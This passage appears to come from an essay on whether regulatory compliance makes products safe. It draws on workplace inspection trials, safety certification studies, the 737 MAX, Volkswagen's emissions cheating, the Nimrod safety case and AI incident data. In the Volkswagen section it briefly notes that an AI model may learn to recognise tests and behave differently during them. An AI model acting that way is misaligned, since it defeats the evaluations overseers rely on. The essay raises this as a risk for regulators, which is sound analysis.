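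The difference between the two figures helps rule out the possibility that employers responded to inspections by discouraging workers from reporting injuries. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, so underreporting would have raised the average cost of a reported injury. That average instead fell by about 18 per cent (0.74 ÷ 0.906 ≈ 0.82), which suggests that serious injuries really became rarer.

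The regulator chose the inspected employers at random, but the researchers had to construct the comparison group because they did not know which employers had been in the draw but not selected. They matched each inspected employer with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. In its review of the study, the US Department of Labor notes that the comparison group might include employers that the regulator selected but never inspected, and it rates the causal evidence as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

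The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) avoided this problem between 2001 and 2010 by using a lottery to decide which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. It also kept records of the workplaces it did not draw. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Workplaces that OSHA drew had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years than those it did not. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 per cent of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

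The 3 per cent reduction in serious injuries understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA inspected only about 80 per cent of the workplaces it drew. The reduction at the workplaces it did inspect was about 4 per cent. Within the following three years, OSHA also inspected 24 per cent of the workplaces it had not drawn, which made the two groups more alike. If the whole effect came from the remaining 56-point difference in inspection rates, each inspection would have prevented about 5 per cent of a workplace's serious injuries. That correction is crude because the workplaces not drawn were inspected later.

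The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 9 per cent, or 2.4 serious injuries prevented per inspection over five years. The researchers had registered the analysis behind the lower figure in advance, which is a reason to give that figure more weight. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent between $1,400 and $4,250 to prevent each serious injury, depending on which estimate is right. Johnson and colleagues also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the greatest benefit.

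The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* fits these results. It finds that regulation helps prevent accidents, and that enforcement has smaller but more consistent effects. However, the inspection studies measure the effect of inspections rather than compliance. An inspection may prevent injuries because the employer fixes a breach, or because managers start paying attention to dangers that no rule covers.

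### Certified safety management systems

A certificate is closer to what an AI provider will have under EN 18286, the European standard for quality management. OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was an international standard for managing workplace health and safety. It required companies to adopt certain processes and procedures but set no maximum injury rate.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data for American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, so a buyer who simply compared certified with uncertified suppliers would mistake this selection effect for a benefit of certification. The researchers therefore matched similar workplaces and compared how their injury records changed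 over time. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 per cent.

Two European studies found less.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues, United States | Certified and matched workplaces, 1995 to 2016 | Fewer cases before certification, and an estimated 20 per cent reduction from it |
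| Dyreborg and colleagues, Denmark | 805 certified and 12,297 other workplaces, 2010 to 2018 | Severe accidents 14 per cent rarer two years before certification and 15 per cent rarer three years after it |
| Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, Spain | 1,898 certified and 3,249 other companies | Fewer minor and serious accidents, though not significantly, but more fatal ones |

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) found that almost all of the difference in accidents between certified and uncertified Danish companies existed two years before certification. A comparison made only afterwards would have attributed a 15 per cent reduction to certification, but at most about 1 percentage point of that appeared during the study. Certification may still help, because companies must introduce the procedures before an auditor can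 certify them, and some of the improvement may have come during that preparation. The paper mentions this possibility, but its data cannot separate it from selection, in which safer companies are more likely to seek certification.

The Spanish study illustrates selection in the opposite direction. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) found certification more common in industries with more accidents. Certified companies had 0.586 fatal accidents per 1,000 employees, nearly 13 times the rate of 0.046 in the others. Builders have more need of a safety certificate than estate agents and also face more danger at work, so the gap does not show that certification causes deaths. The study compares companies at one point in time, so it cannot show how many accidents the certified companies would have had without certification.

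The American estimate is the best evidence that a process standard can reduce harm, because it tracks the same workplaces over time. The Danish study also tracked the same workplaces but found no further improvement, so the benefit is uncertain. AI providers may benefit even less, because such procedures rely on information about harm that providers may not receive. An employer usually learns of an injury in its own factory and often pays for it through insurance premiums and lost working time. The provider of a ranking program rarely hears from applicants the program wrongly rejects, and pays nothing for most of these errors.

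### The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumption about pilots

Even if compliance makes systems safer on average, individual compliant systems can still fail catastrophically. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Two of the aircraft later crashed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

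Both aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of each aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a faulty reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

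Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. This rating determined how much evidence and protection the design needed. Under aviation guidance, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one at most about once in a billion. For a fleet that flies a million hours a year, those limits amount to about ten major failures a year and one catastrophic failure in a thousand years. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, so Boeing could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor if it had rated the activation as catastrophic.

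The pilots were therefore a protective measure, and Boeing had overestimated how reliable they would be. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain did not mention those switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not have that information, and they had no third pilot to help them. Like the operators at the waterworks, they had to pick out the real problem among many warnings.

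Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said, "The problem is it was compliant and not safe" (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*). The committee took this as clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed.

That conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. First, the report came from the committee's Democratic staff, who accepted the claim of compliance from the two organisations with the strongest interest in making it. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so the approval rested partly on false information. Second, airliners certified under the same system crash very rarely, so the two 737 MAX crashes cannot show that the required steps are generally useless, only that one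 wrong assumption can pass through all of them.

### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

American law requires every car sold to have a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. Volkswagen had obtained one for each of the diesel models with which it cheated the emissions test. Its software detected the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed, then switched the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

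Volkswagen's software was a "defeat device", which the Clean Air Act prohibits, so the cars broke the law even while they met the emissions limit in the laboratory. If Volkswagen had described the software honestly in its application, the EPA could have refused the certificate without measuring anything. The EPA failed to detect the violation because the evidence it required could not distinguish a car with a defeat device from a car without one.

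Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the cheating in 2014 by testing cars on the road. More laboratory tests would not have revealed it. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the researchers worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation and found raised emissions in cars with two types of exhaust treatment. A faulty part would probably have affected only one type, so the pattern suggested a common cause.

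Regulators can make cheating on tests harder by varying the tests and adding measurements in real use. An AI developer that programmed a system to behave differently during tests would have to hide that code from its own engineers and anyone else who reads it. A model that has learned to recognise tests contains no such code, and its developer may not know that it behaves differently during them.

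### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the aircraft, completed the previous year. The judge Charles Haddon-Cave examined it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

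The summary of Haddon-Cave's review, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". A fire at a hot pipe was among the hazards it had neither closed nor classified. But at the handover, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work. The Ministry of Defence's team accepted the work without reading it carefully and later rated the fire risk as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of the manufacturer's reports.

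Boeing's engineers had made a wrong assumption about the danger in the 737 MAX, whereas the Nimrod's engineers had listed the danger but nobody followed it up. A reader who searched the Nimrod file for open hazards would have found the pipe. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than they thought, because most of it came from an earlier design or from lighter use. British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the air force used the aircraft much more heavily from the late 1990s. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a hot-air pipe that burst on another Nimrod in 2004.

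*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a later speech, describes how such safety cases come about. Ministry of Defence project teams routinely outsourced them to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. The consultants gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones and wrote long documents partly to justify their invoices. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew it had a safety case. Auditors mostly checked whether someone had followed the procedure for writing a safety case, and seldom whether the argument was sound. A public inquiry into a British rail crash had made similar criticisms years earlier.

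Leveson and other critics cite the Nimrod as a reason to abandon safety cases. Haddon-Cave disagrees and calls them "invaluable" if people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house with help from crews and mechanics, keep them short, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming the system is safe. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement organisation, his review also led to an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. The authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, kept the name "safety case" but separates regulatory compliance from hazard management, which the Nimrod team had confused. These are two of the five areas that a reviewer examines, and each has its own questions. That would make reviewers less likely to overlook an open hazard because the paperwork is complete, provided they read the file.

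### Headlights that American law did not allow

A rule can also keep a safer design off the road. An adaptive headlight leaves the upper beam on and dims only the parts that would dazzle other drivers. Drivers in Europe and Japan could buy such lights for years before Americans could, because the US lighting standard recognised only lower and upper beams. Toyota petitioned NHTSA to change the standard in 2013. Congress ordered a change in 2021, and NHTSA allowed adaptive headlights in February 2022.

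Suppose a car travels at 100 kilometres an hour on a dark road, and its lower beam reveals a pedestrian 60 metres ahead. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop, and hits the pedestrian at about 82 kilometres an hour. If an adaptive beam reveals the pedestrian at 100 metres, the car stops about 3 metres short. Drivers could use the ordinary upper beam instead, but many leave it off to avoid dazzling others.

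NHTSA had good reason to ask how often an adaptive headlight dazzles a motorcyclist because its camera missed the motorcycle. But the old standard excluded the design because of how it worked, regardless of how it would have performed in a glare test. The 2022 rule limits glare and tests for it, so a manufacturer can now comply by showing that its headlights pass. Nobody can say precisely how many lives earlier approval would have saved, because drivers with better lights may also drive faster at night.

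Vehicles without manual controls raise the same problem in a simpler form. Nuro, an American company, built a small driverless delivery vehicle. Federal standards required mirrors and a windscreen, even though the vehicle carried no people who could use them. In February 2020, NHTSA exempted up to 5,000 of the vehicles over two years. Such exemptions let a regulator judge an unusual design on its safety while keeping the rule for ordinary ones. They suit small fleets better than mass production, because the law limits the number of vehicles and each application takes time.

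### What 480 AI incidents can show

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of compliance in reports of AI systems that had caused trouble. They began with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They narrowed these to 480 by keeping only incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that did not fit. They then used a program to search the reports for words and other details indicating monitoring, incident reporting, recalls and similar measures.

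In 77.1 per cent of the incidents, the program found no evidence of the monitoring after sale that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. Of the incidents serious enough that the Act requires a report, 82.9 per cent showed no sign of one. In 57.5 per cent, however, somebody recalled, suspended or withdrew the system, mostly after harm had occurred.

The study's label for the 77.1 per cent, "non-compliance", is misleading. Article 72 binds providers of high-risk systems, and the Act's rules for those systems start to apply only in December 2027, so none of the providers could have breached it. At most, the figure indicates how often an incident would look like a breach if Article 72 had already applied.

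Even then, missing public evidence would not prove a breach. A provider's monitoring records are usually confidential, and a journalist who reports a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention them. Suppose that 80 per cent of providers monitor their systems properly, but journalists mention the monitoring in only one case in ten. A search of press reports would then find no evidence of monitoring in 92 per cent of incidents, although only 20 per cent of providers had failed to monitor. Mumtaz and colleagues recognise this difficulty and use a separate category for insufficient evidence, in which they put 92.2 per cent of the 219 incidents relevant to the EU's data protection law. They are right that undocumented monitoring is of no use to the public, but an authority has to ask for the records before it can call their absence a breach.

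Mumtaz and colleagues also compared incidents that the company's own monitoring detected with those that outsiders detected. They rated 87.5 per cent of the first group as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3 per cent of the second, and concluded that monitoring may be the most effective measure available. But their program used the method of detection as one of its signs of monitoring, so an incident that internal monitoring had caught counted towards compliance almost by definition. The gap would be large even if monitoring prevented no harm. The first group also contained only 24 incidents.

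A more serious problem is that the database contains only failures. To learn whether monitoring prevents harm, researchers also need to know how many monitored and unmonitored systems caused none. Suppose there are 10,000 systems and 100 incidents, 90 of them in unmonitored systems. Monitoring would look effective if half the systems were monitored, but if only 1,000 were, both groups would have the same incident rate. The incident reports do not include how many systems were monitored.

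| Systems with monitoring | Incidents per 1,000 monitored systems | Incidents per 1,000 unmonitored systems | Monitoring appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 9.5 | Harmful |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | Useless |
| 5,000 | 2 | 18 | Very effective |

Monitoring also affects which incidents become public. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database never records faults that a company notices early and corrects quietly. The workplace studies avoided these problems because they had injury records for workplaces with and without an inspection or a certificate. The studies of recalled medical devices also started from a list of cleared devices, including devices that had not been recalled.

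The EU's transition rules may allow a better study, because only ranking programs first sold on or after 2 December 2027 need a conformity assessment. Researchers could compare error rates in programs first sold before and after the cutoff, much as others compared winners and losers of the OSHA lottery. However, providers can choose when to start selling, so those with the weakest evidence may rush to sell before the deadline. Researchers would also have to test the programs themselves, because providers of the older ones may have no duty to report incidents.

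### Liability after compliance

Courts have long treated safety and compliance as separate questions. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarised the usual American rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A product that breaches a safety regulation counts as defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce. If the product complies, a court may take that into account but can still find it defective.

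The rule makes sense if a regulation sets a minimum. Suppose the camera above the factory press meets every applicable standard but misses a worker's dark glove, and the press crushes her hand. Her lawyer might argue that a light curtain, which stops a press when anything breaks a beam, would have prevented the injury at reasonable cost. The manufacturer could reply that experts wrote the standard with cameras in mind. A jury would give that reply more weight if the experts had considered gloves.

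Federal law sometimes protects a compliant manufacturer, as it protected Medtronic's approved catheter. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's-side air bag, even though the vehicle safety law preserves common-law liability. The regulator had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a jury that required air bags would have removed that choice. Compliance thus protects a manufacturer best where the regulator considered the alternative and chose to allow both, and much less where a rule merely fails to mention a danger.

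The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other factors, the relevant safety requirements, the product's foreseeable use, and its ability to keep learning after sale.

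As in the United States, non-compliance counts against a manufacturer more than compliance counts in its favour. If an injured person proves that a product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that the product was defective. A missing CE marking would hardly be enough, because the marking itself does not prevent injury. Compliance does not create a presumption that the product was not defective. The AI Act's presumption of conformity covers only the Act's own requirements, so a provider that followed every harmonised standard can still lose a claim for damages. Compliance is a complete defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect, for example by prescribing the dangerous feature.

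Under the directive, safety evidence can also be used in court. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The safety case for the press could then help the manufacturer if it includes a report that engineers tested dark gloves and found no misses, or the worker if it includes a note raising the question of gloves with no sign that anyone answered it. Some companies may respond by writing down fewer doubts, which would make their safety cases worse. This is also a poor strategy in court, because people may ask whether a company that recorded no doubts looked for any.

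The directive takes effect almost a year before the AI Act's requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, and about 20 months before those for AI in regulated products. During that time, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective AI system that the Act does not yet require it to assess. But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination and purely financial loss are not by themselves grounds for a claim. The applicant in Lisbon would have to sue under anti-discrimination law instead, even if the program that rejected her was plainly defective.
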